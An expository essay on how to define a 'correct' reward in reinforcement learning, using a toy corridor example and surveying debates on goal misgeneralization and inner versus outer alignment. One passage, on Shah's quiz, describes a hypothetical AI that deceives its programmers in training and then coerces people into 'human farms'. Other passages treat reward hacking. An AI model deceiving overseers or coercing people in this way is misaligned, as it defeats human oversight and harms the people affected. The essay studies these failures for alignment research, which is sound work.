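# Whether a Reward Checked Only on Training States Can Be Called Correct

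## How rewards are used in training, and three meanings of "correct"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns a high total of numerical rewards. The program's designers decide what earns reward. Engineers use this method to train programs that play games, steer robots and hold conversations.

Researchers have reported trained systems that competently pursued a goal nobody intended, and have said that the reward was not at fault. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) makes this claim in its title. A reward can be "correct" in at least three senses. It may match what the designer wants in the situations that came up during training, in every possible situation, or in the situations the finished system meets in use. A reward can be correct in one sense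 but not in another, and a designer who has only the training record cannot check all three equally well.

### States, actions and policies

The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), splits every problem of this kind into an agent, which makes the choices, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each step, the agent receives a state (informally, whatever information it has about its environment at that moment) and takes an action. One step later, it receives a number, called the reward, and a new state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For each state, it gives either an action or a probability for each available action.

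Their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of an office robot that collects empty drink cans. It has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for a can, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, recharge. The reward is +1 for each can and −3 each time the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot. One policy is "search when high, recharge when low". Another is "always search", which may well collect more cans and need more rescues. The agent's objective is to maximize total reward over the long run, so a good policy will sometimes take a step that earns nothing, such as recharging, in order to earn more later.

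Training usually starts from a policy that acts more or less at random. The agent acts for a while, and the computer records the state, action, reward and next state at each step. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions with good results become more likely and actions with poor results less likely. The adjusted policy produces new records, and the cycle repeats, often millions of times. In their chapter *Introduction*, Sutton and Barto call the reward signal the primary basis for altering the policy. Most algorithms also use the agent's own experience to estimate the value of a state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there onward.

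Let θ be the policy's adjustable parameters and H the latest batch of records. Training repeats the step θ ← U(θ, H), where U is the learning algorithm. The designer's reward rule affects that step only through the numbers in H. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point in a footnote: for many reinforcement learning algorithms, the training dataset is the collection of these records.

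A short argument shows how much follows from this. Take two reward rules that give the same number everywhere the agent goes in training, and run the algorithm once with each, using the same random numbers both times. Both runs start from the same policy, so the agent takes the same actions and reaches the same states. The rewards match by assumption, so the adjustments match, so the next policies match, and so on to the end. The two runs deliver the same trained system, whatever the two rules would have paid in places where the agent never went. Rohin Shah's post *Pop quiz* (2023) draws the practical consequence: if the feedback is wrong only on inputs that never occurred in training, correcting it does not change the system that comes out. (Some algorithms also ask for rewards in imagined states. Those states then count as visited, because the agent received a score there.)

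The trained policy also acts in states it never visited during training. Modern policies are neural networks, which use the same parameters for all states, so an adjustment prompted by one state changes behaviour in others too. If the policy were instead a table with one row per state, the rows for unvisited states would keep their starting values. Many different policies can do equally well on the training records. Which one training produces depends, according to Shah and colleagues, on chance and on inductive biases, the built-in tendencies of a network and its learning algorithm to favour some solutions over others.

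### The reward function and the reward signal

Two different things go by the name "reward". A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to every state, or to every state and action, including those the agent never meets. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as R: S × A × S → ℝ, where S is the set of all valid states and A the set of all valid actions; the function takes a state, an action and the next state, and returns a real number. The reward signal is the list of numbers actually handed out during training. (Sutton and Barto are looser, and sometimes describe the signal itself as a function of state and action.)

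The reward function and the agent's path together determine the reward signal. But the signal is a finite list of numbers, and it doesn't determine the function's value at states the agent never visited. If the reward is computed by code, anyone can run the code on an unvisited state to find its reward. If the reward comes from human judges, an unvisited state may have no settled reward, because someone first has to specify the circumstances in which the judges would have been asked.

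The standard for either kind is the intended reward, R*, the reward function that would express what the designer wants. Usually nobody has written it down. Sutton and Barto insist that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished", and warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, since it might find a way to take pieces and still lose the game. Spotting that fault requires some understanding of R*, and chess is an unusually easy case because R* is "win the game".

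### Three definitions

Let T be the set of visited states, those in which the agent received a score during training. Let D be the distribution of states in deployment, meaning how often each state occurs when the system is in use. To simplify the notation, let the reward depend only on the state.

- Visited-state correctness: R(s) = R*(s) for every state s in T.
- All-state correctness: R(s) = R*(s) for every state s in S.
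- Deployment correctness: the average of |R(s) − R*(s)|, with s drawn from D, is at most ε, where ε is a small tolerance that the designer chooses.

Different authors use different meanings, and critics have argued that visited-state correctness is so weak that every reward satisfies it. When the reward also depends on actions, T has to contain state-action pairs, and an agent can visit a state many times without trying a particular action there. D depends partly on the trained policy, since an agent that keeps walking reaches different states from one that stands still.

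### A corridor with eight cells

In this example, a corridor has eight cells, numbered 1 to 8. The agent visits cells 1 to 5 in training. In deployment, it spends a quarter of its time in each of cells 4 to 7. The intended reward, R*, is +1 in cell 5, −1 in cell 7 and 0 everywhere else. Three candidate rewards each match R* in all but one cell.

| Reward | Difference from R* | Correct on visited states (1–5)? | Correct in deployment (4–7)? | Correct on all states (1–8)? |
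|---|---|---|---|---|
| R* itself | none | yes | yes | yes |
| A | +1 in cell 7 instead of −1 | yes | no | no |
| B | +1 in cell 8 instead of 0 | yes | yes | no |
| C | +1 in cell 1 instead of 0 | no | yes | no |

All-state correctness implies the other two. If R and R* match in all eight cells, they match in any five of them, and their average difference is zero whatever weights D assigns. The converse is false. Reward B is correct both on the visited states and in deployment, but it is wrong in cell 8, which neither training nor deployment reaches.

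Visited-state correctness and deployment correctness are independent. Reward A is correct on every state visited in training, yet it rewards the one thing the designer wanted to discourage. Reward C is visibly wrong in training, but only in a cell the agent never enters in deployment.

C is not the safer reward to train on, even though it is correct in every deployment state. A, B and R* assign the same rewards in cells 1 to 5, so by the argument about matching runs, all three produce the same agent. The error in A therefore never affects the policy. The error in C does, because the agent collects reward for standing in cell 1 and may learn to stay there. Deployment correctness describes only the reward function, so an agent trained on a deployment-correct reward can still learn the wrong behavior.

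Whether A counts as correct in deployment also depends on the weights and the tolerance ε. A's error in cell 7 has size 2, and the agent is there a quarter of the time, so the average error is 0.5. If the agent were there on only one step in a hundred, the average would be 0.02, and A would count as correct under a tolerance of 0.05 despite its large error in a rare state. Setting ε to zero prevents this, but it requires an exact match in every state that has any chance of occurring.

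### What counts as agreement

The table uses the strictest test, which requires two reward functions to give equal numbers. This is too strict for many purposes, because the designer cares about behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study two looser tests: whether the reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and whether they have the same best policies. Equal numbers guarantee the same ranking, and the same ranking guarantees the same best policies, but neither implication holds in reverse.

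For example, suppose the agent walks to some cell in the corridor and stops, and only the cell where it stops earns reward. Under R*, stopping in cell 5 is best, stopping in cell 7 is worst, and the other cells tie in between. Multiplying R* by ten changes the rewards in cells 5 and 7 but not the ranking. Replacing the −1 in cell 7 with 0 does change the ranking, because stopping in cell 7 is then no worse than stopping in cell 6. Stopping in cell 5 is still best, so an agent that found the best policy would behave as intended, but an agent that falls short of it has no reason to prefer cell 6 to cell 7.

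The ranking test is stricter than it looks because it also covers policies that choose at random. Changing the reward in cell 7 to −5 keeps the single cells in the same order. But a policy that stops in cell 5 half the time and in cell 7 the other half earns an average of 0 under R*, the same as stopping in cell 6. Under the altered reward, it averages −2, which is less than stopping in cell 6.

Two reward functions can also be numerically close, as deployment correctness requires, and still rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate point out that this happens with a reward function scaled down to tiny values and its own negative. In the corridor, for example, 0.01 × R* and −0.01 × R* differ by at most 0.02 in any cell. A tolerance therefore means little unless the scale of the rewards is fixed.

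A ranking also depends on what can happen in the environment. If a locked door kept the agent out of cell 8, reward B would rank every policy just as R* does, although it would still fail the test of equal numbers on all states. Reward A fails even the loosest test in deployment, because it makes cell 7 as good a place to stop as cell 5. If reward C gave 0.5 instead of 1 in cell 1, it would still fail on numbers and on ranking in training, but it would keep the right best policy.

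### Two names for failure

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues define it as a case where the system earns little of the training reward in a new situation while acting as if it were optimizing some other reward.

Reward misspecification occurs when the reward encourages behaviour the designer does not want. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) gives the example of a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

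The best-known case of goal misgeneralization resembles the corridor. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the corridor agent has likewise learned to keep walking right, which took it to cell 5 in training and takes it on to cell 7 in deployment. Richard Ngo's essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) classifies competent but undesirable behaviour as reward misspecification if the original reward function gives it a high score and as goal misgeneralization if the score is low. If the designer trained the agent with R*, the walk to cell 7 scores −1 and the failure is goal misgeneralization. If the designer used A, the walk scores +1 and the failure is reward misspecification. Yet the two training runs were identical,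 and so are the two agents. The diagnoses differ only because the designer wrote down a different number for a cell the agent never entered in training. Ngo acknowledges a difficulty here, since his scheme requires someone to evaluate the training reward in the new environment, while the agent's behaviour there depends on the rewards it received in the old one.

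## What researchers mean when they call a reward correct

Before blaming a failure on the reward, researchers have to decide whether to judge it by the scores the agent received in training or by those the same rule would have given it later. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. published their accounts of goal misgeneralization in the same year and cite each other, but they mean different things by a correct reward.

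Much of the argument took place on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on whether AI systems do what people intend. Writers there distinguish between outer and inner alignment. *Outer vs inner misalignment* opens by roughly defining outer alignment as specifying a reward function that captures human preferences, and inner alignment as ensuring that a policy trained on that function tries to act on those preferences. A correct reward is one that is outer aligned, so every definition of outer alignment is also a proposed definition of a correct reward.

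### A rule for every state, or a record of feedback

Langosco and colleagues start with a reward function R on all valid states and actions, and they call R the "intended objective". In the notation of the corridor example, they set R equal to R*. They therefore assume that R is correct in every state, and their definition can't express a difference between R and R*. The assumption is reasonable for CoinRun, where the reward is 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else, wherever the coin is.

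Their formal definition also needs R to have a value in the test environment. Let τ be a trajectory, the path that a policy takes through the environment. The definition compares two explanations of τ. Perhaps an agent with some goal produced it, which has probability

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R),

where η_agt(R) is the prior probability of the goal R and p_agt(τ | R) is the chance of seeing this path from an agent that pursues R. Or perhaps a "device" produced it, meaning a policy that optimizes nothing, and p_dev(τ) is the corresponding sum over devices. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns a low test reward and, on average over its test trajectories, p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ). Comparing the probabilities screens out agents that merely get stuck or wander about. (Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the sums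 quickly become intractable in large environments.) The low test reward is what bears on correctness, because someone has to evaluate R in places that training may never have reached.

Goal misgeneralization, they write, may cause failure "even if the reward function is perfectly specified". A footnote follows Ngo in calling a failure goal misgeneralization if the unintended behaviour scores low on the training reward, and reward misspecification if it scores high. Applying this test means scoring the agent's behaviour in the new environment, which requires the reward only at the states the agent reached there. In the corridor, the test would never use the reward at cell 8. The test therefore covers fewer states than the definition, which assumes the reward is correct on all of them.

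Their next sentence deals with a reward that is right in training only. A designer may specify a proxy that yields good training performance but fails out of distribution, meaning in situations unlike those of training, and they file this under reward misspecification. Reward A in the corridor is such a proxy. Langosco and colleagues therefore cannot mean visited-state correctness. (The line blurs in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach yellow lines has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Its preference for the gem is a failure, they say, "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems".)

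Shah and colleagues use visited-state correctness, judging feedback only on the states an agent visits in training. In their definition, a model misgeneralizes "despite receiving correct feedback during training". One of their agents learned to follow a partner that visited coloured spheres in the right order, and it kept following when a new partner got the order wrong. They see no reward misspecification in this, because training only ever rewarded the right order. They attribute the failure to underspecification, meaning that the feedback was accurate but fitted more than one goal.

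The same paper also contains a stricter standard, in its description of specification gaming, the failure that follows from a wrong score. It says that the feedback is then incorrect in some way, and adds in brackets that "the optimal behavior for this score function is undesirable". The bracketed condition is a separate test, and the two can give different answers. Reward A gives only correct feedback in training, yet stopping in cell 7 is optimal under it. An agent that trains on A and then walks to cell 7 is a case of goal misgeneralization by the feedback test, but of specification gaming by the test of optimal behaviour. The milder version of reward C, which gives 0.5 in cell 1, provides wrong feedback, but the optimal behaviour under it is the intended one.

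One reading removes the conflict. In the paper's formal model, a scoring function s evaluates a model on a given training dataset, so "optimal" could mean optimal on that dataset, and reward A then passes both tests. But the paper also uses s after training is over. It says that goal misgeneralization occurs when the model has the capabilities to achieve the intended goal in the test setting, and identifies that goal as the one "given by scoring function s", while its behaviour fits some other goal. Here s has to express the designer's intention in situations outside the dataset. (This definition also asks more of the model than the one by Langosco and colleagues. Quick tuning must be enough to make the model perform the intended task in the test setting. Otherwise Shah and colleagues call the failure one of capability.)

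They also borrow three objectives from earlier work by Ortega and colleagues. The ideal objective describes the good behaviour the designers have in mind, the design objective is the one "actually used to build the AI system", and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what happens. A gap between the ideal and design objectives is outer misalignment, or specification gaming, and a gap between the design and revealed objectives is inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralization. The scheme leaves open what the design objective includes. If it is the whole function the designer wrote down, reward A differs from the ideal and the walk to cell 7 is a specification failure. If it is only what went into building the system, the design objective stops at cell 5, and A is as good as R*.

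It can be hard to determine even what the training feedback rewarded. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned from human preferences, answered a question about shoplifting with detailed advice. Shah and colleagues speculate that training included few harmful questions, so the feedback fitted "be informative" as well as it fitted the intended goal. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness above harmlessness and may have preferred such answers. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on harmful questions were "probably quite noisy". Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided.

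### Judging a reward by its best policies

In *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, Hubinger (2020) defines an objective function as outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned. A model is intent aligned, roughly, if it would do nothing that people judge bad or dangerous if it pursued its apparent objective without mistakes. An objective of maximizing paperclips is therefore not outer aligned, however much data there is. The definition depends only on optimal models, not on how a model is actually trained or on which states.

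Hubinger's definition, which refers to "infinite data", is close to deployment correctness, although the phrase suggests all-state correctness. He added a footnote after a reader asked which distribution the data was supposed to come from. *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* now requires the model to have optimal loss on every data point it "ever encounters" and, in reinforcement learning, to follow the optimal policy for the environment it actually experiences. In a separate discussion, he explained that he meant all training and deployment data, which excludes states that occur in neither. Unlike deployment correctness, the definition requires only that the best policies be acceptable and does not require reward values to match.

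An optimal policy may visit places that the trained policy avoids. Reward B, whose only error is in cell 8, passes Hubinger's test if the door to that cell is locked. If the door is open, walking to cell 8 and stopping there is optimal under B. B then fails, if any loss of intended reward counts as bad, even though the trained policy avoids the cell. One reviewer found the definitions confusing and wanted mathematical notation and at least a toy model.

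Hubinger's definition requires all of a reward's best policies to be acceptable, so it rejects reward A, for which stopping in cell 7 is a best policy but a bad one. A participant in the forum's discussions proposed a laxer rule, under which an objective is good enough if some aligned model is optimal for it. Reward A meets that rule. If training then finds a different optimum, he attributed the problem to the data. He thought it practically impossible to write an objective whose every optimum is acceptable.

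John Wentworth, another researcher on the forum, argued that nobody can judge an objective apart from its data. He starts from the usual formula for the best policy,

π* = argmax_π E[Σ_t r_t | π],

where r_t is the reward at step t. An expectation needs a distribution, and Wentworth uses the one from training. Suppose that training produces a policy which behaves badly in deployment. If the policy was optimal in training, then the objective and the training environment together favour bad systems, and he calls that an outer alignment failure. If it was not optimal, the training algorithm failed to find the best policy. There is no third case in which the objective was right and the optimization perfect. His example is evolution. Wanting contraception did nothing to reduce our ancestors' fertility, because they had no pills to take, and it reduces fertility now. Reproductive success in the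 ancestral environment and reproductive success in the modern one are therefore two objectives, though a biologist would write the same formula for both.

Hubinger replied that in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, perfect loss means the right answer on every data point, however rare, so the data distribution doesn't matter. Wentworth answered with the example of a program that predicts cancer from MRI scans. A scan doesn't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, so with unlimited data the same image will appear with both labels, and the best prediction is whichever label is more common. If 60% of patients with a certain image have cancer in the training hospitals, but only 40% do in the hospitals that later use the program, the best prediction for that image changes from cancer to no cancer, even though the scoring rule is the same and the image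 appeared many times in training. Pooling the data doesn't help until someone decides how much should come from each source.

Wentworth makes the stronger case in this exchange. He and Hubinger had less to disagree about in reinforcement learning, because a reinforcement learning agent maximizes an average, and Hubinger accepted that frequencies matter. Hubinger stipulated that the distribution is that of the environment the model will meet in deployment.

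Ngo complained instead that no training environment matches deployment exactly, so Wentworth's account makes practically every mistake by a deployed system an outer alignment failure, and the label no longer distinguishes some mistakes from others. Ngo wanted to reserve the label for behaviour that the training reward function, "or a natural generalisation of it", would have rewarded highly. Wentworth then agreed to split his notion into two conditions. The first is that the reward function must give good policies high reward when they are evaluated on the deployment distribution. The second is robustness, meaning that policies which do well in training also do well in deployment. The first condition is deployment correctness, applied to whole policies instead of single states.

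Another participant welcomed the split and then moved the condition on the reward back to training. In this version, a reward is outer aligned if it encourages good behaviour on the training distribution, and how the learned policy behaves in deployment is a separate question. The main attraction of this definition is that people can check whether a reward meets it. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021) calls Hubinger's side the "objective-focused approach" and Rohin Shah's the "generalization-focused approach".

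If a reward is judged only on training states, an aligned policy can't be defined as one that follows its reward. For example, a reward that gives +100 for stepping into lava is correct on the training distribution if no training map contains lava. Under that definition, an agent that walked into lava to collect the 100 would count as aligned. The generalization-focused approach avoids this result because it compares the deployed policy with what people want, not with the training reward.

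Another definition from the forum combines the training distribution with the optimum. Under it, a reward is outer aligned if some aligned policy earns a higher average reward on the training distribution than any unaligned policy does. No reward can meet this condition once training leaves out a state that matters, because changing the aligned policy to do harm only in that state makes it unaligned without changing its training average.

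### When the reward has no settled value outside training

Most of these definitions, like Ngo's classification by score, which he calls framing 1, assume that the reward has a definite value in the new situation. According to *Outer vs inner misalignment*, this makes sense when the environments are fairly similar, as with playing Go against a program and then against a person, or when the reward is fairly general, as human evaluation is. After a large shift, such as from simulation to the real world, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward, "even for human evaluators". One extension might score the new behaviour high and another low, even though both match every reward recorded in training.

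Ngo's framing 1.5 avoids the problem by asking what caused the misbehaviour. The failure is outer if the main cause was incorrect training rewards, and inner if it was the inductive biases of the network and its learning algorithm. Ngo suggests measuring this by how much the designer would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the failure. If a few training examples had a large effect and were easy to correct, the rewards were at fault. The framing considers only rewards that the agent received, so it amounts to a graded version of visited-state correctness. Ngo calls it a rough intuitive classification, since rewards and biases both contribute to every action.

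Framing 2 concerns goals rather than behaviour. Ngo defines goals as internal representations of outcomes that correlate strongly with the policy's estimates of value. Misaligned goals count as an outer failure to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented them, even if the original rewards were correct. In the corridor example, R* contained no mistake, but the designer might have prevented the walk to cell 7 by adding a small bonus for slowing down near cell 5. If engineers learn to reward a network's internal activity as well as its actions, they will be able to prevent more failures through the reward, so more failures will count as outer. Ngo regards this dependence on technology as an advantage.

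His framing 3 covers systems that keep learning after release, so the set of visited states keeps growing. Under this framing, a failure counts as outer if better feedback during deployment could have changed the policy's goals in time to prevent a catastrophe.

In 2023, Rohin Shah described a quiz he had given to more than ten full-time alignment researchers to see how they apply the labels. In the quiz, an AI system writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Human programmers merge the useful ones into the program, and the system earns a reward for each merge. During training, the programmers always judge usefulness correctly. After deployment, the system builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging requests that add useless print statements. A majority of the researchers called this outer misalignment. Shah then added that the system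 had noticed it was in training and had written useful code to trick the programmers while already planning the farms. Almost everyone called this version inner misalignment.

These answers are inconsistent. The version with the trick adds a detail to the original story, so if that version is clearly inner misalignment, the original must be either inner misalignment or undecided.

An objective-based classification compares the ideal, design and revealed objectives, but in this case it does not clearly settle whether the failure is inner or outer. If the design objective is how well a request implements the desired feature, as judged by a programmer, the farms get little reward and the failure is inner. If it is the probability that a programmer merges the request, the farms get a great deal of reward and the failure is outer. Both descriptions fit every reward the system received, so choosing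 between them requires saying what the programmers "would have" done in a situation that never arose. CoinRun is easier to classify because its reward is a piece of code.

Under a generalization-based classification, a failure is outer misalignment if the feedback on the actual training data was bad, and inner misalignment if that feedback was good but the system still went wrong. Both versions of the quiz are inner misalignment if good feedback means rewarding good outputs. If the outputs must also have been chosen for the right reasons, the version with the trick becomes outer misalignment, because the programmers rewarded useful code that the system wrote to deceive them, and the original story becomes ambiguous.

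Shah sees a practical advantage in the generalization-based approach because it points designers to a remedy, which is to repair bad feedback or train on more varied situations. An objective-based diagnosis may lead them to correct rewards for inputs that training never used, which would have no effect on the system. Even when looking only at training, however, designers still have to answer some counterfactual questions. They need to know how the programmers would have scored other actions in the same situations, such as a request that left out a feature to avoid a security hole.

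Shah had told the researchers in the quiz that the training feedback was always right, and most of them still blamed the reward, which suggests that they meant something other than correctness on the states visited in training. However, the quiz was small and informal, the researchers answered quickly, and Shah says that they changed their minds soon after further discussion. One commenter explained that he had found the original story ambiguous and had picked outer misalignment as the likelier cause. Shah and colleagues had earlier told a similar story, about a coding assistant that pursues clicks on the "merge" button, and presented it as goal misgeneralization. Shah recommends discussing feedback quality and the distribution of the data instead of sorting failures into outer and inner.

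The researcher Steven Byrnes defends the distinction between inner and outer misalignment for systems whose reward depends only on external behaviour. He classes both versions of the quiz as inner misalignment, because nobody can point to a moment in training when the system acted against the programmers' intention and still earned a reward. Outer misalignment means that the system was rewarded for doing the wrong thing or punished for doing the right thing. If this happens rarely or never, Byrnes says, the reward function represents the designer's intention as well as a function of that form can, and a replacement that sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour would be worse. This is a clear argument that correctness on visited states is the most one can ask of a reward. Byrnes still considers training on external behaviour alone "almost definitely a terrible plan", and he adds that the two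 labels stop being meaningful once the reward can depend on the system's thoughts.

Shah recognized this as his generalization-based classification, with good feedback defined by actions alone, and objected that most real failures are a mixture. Byrnes wrote "rarely" without specifying how many wrong scores it takes for the reward to be at fault, and a large set of human judgements will contain some errors. Another commenter objected that talk of a system "internalizing" its true reward has no meaning outside the training distribution, where many different goals fit the same scores. Byrnes largely agreed, and classed such cases as "ambiguity in the reward signal". For example, the scores might have been for a button being pressed, or for a human pressing it.

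Some of the disagreement may come from how much people expect the reward to cover. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* notes that the terms first applied to artificial general intelligence, where outer alignment meant writing down a reward for all of human values. For a narrow system, such as one that answers questions, rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones already seems correct. The researchers who blamed the reward in Shah's quiz may have expected it to cover all of human values. It left out nearly everything people value, including not being made to live on a farm and merge pull requests, but it made no mistakes as a reward for useful code.

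### Judging a reward by its results

In an older approach, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) judge a reward by how well agents trained on it perform over a distribution of environments, rather than by comparing it with R* state by state. Langosco and colleagues report a related observation from Singh and colleagues (2010) that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy. For example, the can-collecting robot might learn faster with a small bonus for approaching a can. The bonus makes the reward wrong in many visited states, but it could still be the better reward to use. Whether a reward is good in this sense depends on the learning algorithm and the set of environments.

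Alex Turner rejects the search for a correct objective more broadly. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarizes his argument against a common strategy, which is to capture "what we want" very precisely in a loss function (a score that training tries to make small), train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about optimizing it. Turner argues that each step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. If he is right, designers can build acceptable systems without writing a reward that is correct on all states.

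The table matches each definition with the notion it fits best.

| Author | Wording or criterion | Notion of correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | "perfectly specified"; misspecified if unintended behaviour scores highly | All-state by assumption; deployment in the test for misspecification |
| Shah and colleagues, on goal misgeneralization | "correct feedback during training" | Visited-state |
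| Shah and colleagues, on specification gaming | "the optimal behavior for this score function is undesirable" | All-state, unless "optimal" means optimal on the training data |
| Hubinger | All optimal models are intent aligned, given "infinite data" | Training and deployment states together, judged by best policies |
| Wentworth, original argument | Every system that does well in training does well in deployment | None of the three; judges reward and training data jointly |
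| Wentworth, after the split | Good policies get high reward on the deployment distribution | Deployment |
| Ngo, framing 1 | Misspecified if undesirable behaviour gets high reward under the original function | Deployment, where the reward has a settled value |
| Ngo, framing 1.5 | At fault if "incorrect training rewards" were the main cause | Visited-state, by degrees |
| Rohin Shah, objective-based | The design objective matches the ideal objective | All-state or deployment, depending on the counterfactual chosen |
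| Rohin Shah, generalization-based | The feedback on the actual training data was good | Visited-state |
| Byrnes | Wrong behaviour rarely or never earned reward in training | Visited-state |
| Singh, Lewis and Barto | Agents trained on the reward do well over a distribution of environments | None of the three; judges the reward by its results |

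## Whether agreement on visited states makes every reward correct

The complaint that every reward is correct on its visited states can mean that literally every reward passes the test, that nothing outside training can count against a reward, that the result depends on how capable the agent was, or that every reward passes once people infer the designer's intention from the reward itself. Only the first of these four claims is false.

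### Most rewards fail the test

Suppose each of the corridor's eight cells can have a reward of −1, 0 or 1. That allows 3⁸ = 6,561 reward functions. A function is correct on the visited states if it matches R* in cells 1 to 5. Only cells 6, 7 and 8 can then vary, so 3³ = 27 functions meet this condition and the other 6,534 do not.

Most of the functions also fail a more forgiving test, which requires only that the reward make cell 5 the single best place to stop among the five visited cells. Sixteen combinations pass with 1 in cell 5 and either 0 or −1 in each of the other four, and one more passes with 0 in cell 5 and −1 in the other four. For each of these 17 combinations, there are 27 ways to fill in cells 6 to 8, so 459 functions pass, or 7% of the total.

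If the agent has visited k cells, one function in 3ᵏ passes the strict test, so fewer pass as it visits more. All 6,561 pass only when k is zero, before training has begun.

Designers do write rewards that are wrong on visited states. In the earlier example of a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways, the reward is wrong as soon as queues form on the local streets during training.

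The critics are right that a pass gives no information about the remaining cells. Only three of the 27 functions that pass also match R* in cells 6 and 7, which the agent will enter in deployment. Under 19 of the 27, at least one cell beyond cell 5 is as good a place to stop as cell 5.

### Failures outside training

Visited-state correctness is defined only over the states in T, so nothing that happens in any other state can count against the reward. When a system fails in a new state, a reward that was correct in this sense may still be wrong there. Its correctness on T does rule out one explanation of the failure, that training rewarded the agent for the wrong behaviour.

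A designer can therefore make a bad reward count as correct by removing states from training. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of a +100 reward for stepping into lava, which counts as correct only because the training maps contain no lava.

A policy that maximizes a reward does what the designer wants if the reward is correct on all states. The example shows that this may not hold if the reward is correct only on the visited states and the policy maximizes it everywhere. Calling the reward correct on the visited states is still an accurate description of the training record.

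### Values that training never used

Another forum participant argued on causal grounds for ignoring unvisited states. Even when people can work out what reward a system would have received in a new situation, that reward did not influence the system, so the participant thought it would be "silly" to classify the system's failures by it. Rohin Shah agreed that this was another good reason to distrust classifications based on objectives.

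The argument depends on the matching training runs described earlier. A designer who corrects reward A in cell 7 and repeats the training will get the same agent.

This seems to weaken the lava example. The agent never received the +100, so it cannot have learned from that reward to seek lava. Training on the same maps with a reward of −100 for lava would have produced the same policy. If the policy does walk into lava, the cause is the rest of the training or the network's inductive biases, and its agreement with the +100 is a coincidence.

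Alex Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* describes a related view, the "loss-as-chisel framing", in which a loss function can shape a network without describing what the finished network should pursue, just as a chisel shapes a statue without resembling it. Turner uses humans as his example. According to shard theory, his account of how values form, human values are inner alignment failures relative to the brain's reward circuitry. A designer who insists that the goal match the reward perfectly therefore rules out the only process known to have produced human-compatible values.

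The causal argument holds only if the correction leaves the scores on visited states unchanged and nobody uses the reward again after training. The first condition is easy to meet when the reward is a piece of code with a separate line for lava. It is harder to meet with a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to predict how good an output is, because the same parameters produce all its scores. Adding judgements about lava could shift the scores for grass and so change the agent's training.

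### Using the reward again

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested whether a learned reward that worked well for one agent would also work for a new agent trained on it. They first trained an agent and a reward model together. In place of human judges, a program compared pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and tended to favour the clip that earned more under a true reward, which the researchers knew. The reward model learned to predict these comparisons, and the agent trained on the model's scores. The researchers then froze the model, used it to train a new, randomly initialised agent, and measured how much true reward that agent earned.

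In one experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons but kept the number of comparisons fixed. They did ten runs for each setting, with five new agents per run. More training improved the first agent but made the new agents worse. When the first agent trained for 8 million steps in total, nearly all its clips showed high-reward behaviour, whereas with 1 million steps the clips covered good and bad behaviour more evenly. The researchers suspect that the reward model trained on the 8-million-step clips had learned too little about bad running, and every new agent starts out running badly. They found no significant effect of this kind in their simpler environments.

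A second experiment used two rooms joined by a small doorway, with reward for staying in the inside room. The first agent mostly stayed inside, so the reward model was trained on few clips from the outside room, and its scores there could be almost anything. The researchers call the very high ones "reward delusions". With a single network as the reward model, some new policies did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse and received almost no reward. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the first agent. The first agent performed about equally well with either design, so its performance alone would have given a designer no reason to prefer one.

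These results limit the causal argument to a single round of training. McKinney and colleagues concede that the faults may not matter to someone who wants only the first agent and can throw the reward away. They add that such a method has learned a policy, and that nobody should describe it as learning a reward function. (HalfCheetah is an imperfect test of visited-state correctness. The first agent also ran badly at the beginning, so it had been in some of the states where the new agents went wrong, but an earlier version of the model scored it there.)

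Retraining can also go well. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports near-optimal performance from new agents trained from scratch on repaired rewards in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance deteriorated when a new agent trained for many more steps than the researchers had used during the repair. The repaired reward was good enough only for a certain amount of optimization. The paper advises using the same number of steps both times.

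Rewards on unvisited states also matter if the agent keeps learning after release. Suppose one corridor agent trains on A and another on R*, and the two are identical when training ends. Both then walk to cell 7, where the first receives +1 from A and may learn to stay, while the second receives −1 from R* and may learn to turn back. The reward in cell 7 doesn't affect the first visit, but it can affect every later one. A also changes from correct to incorrect, because cell 7 is now a visited state.

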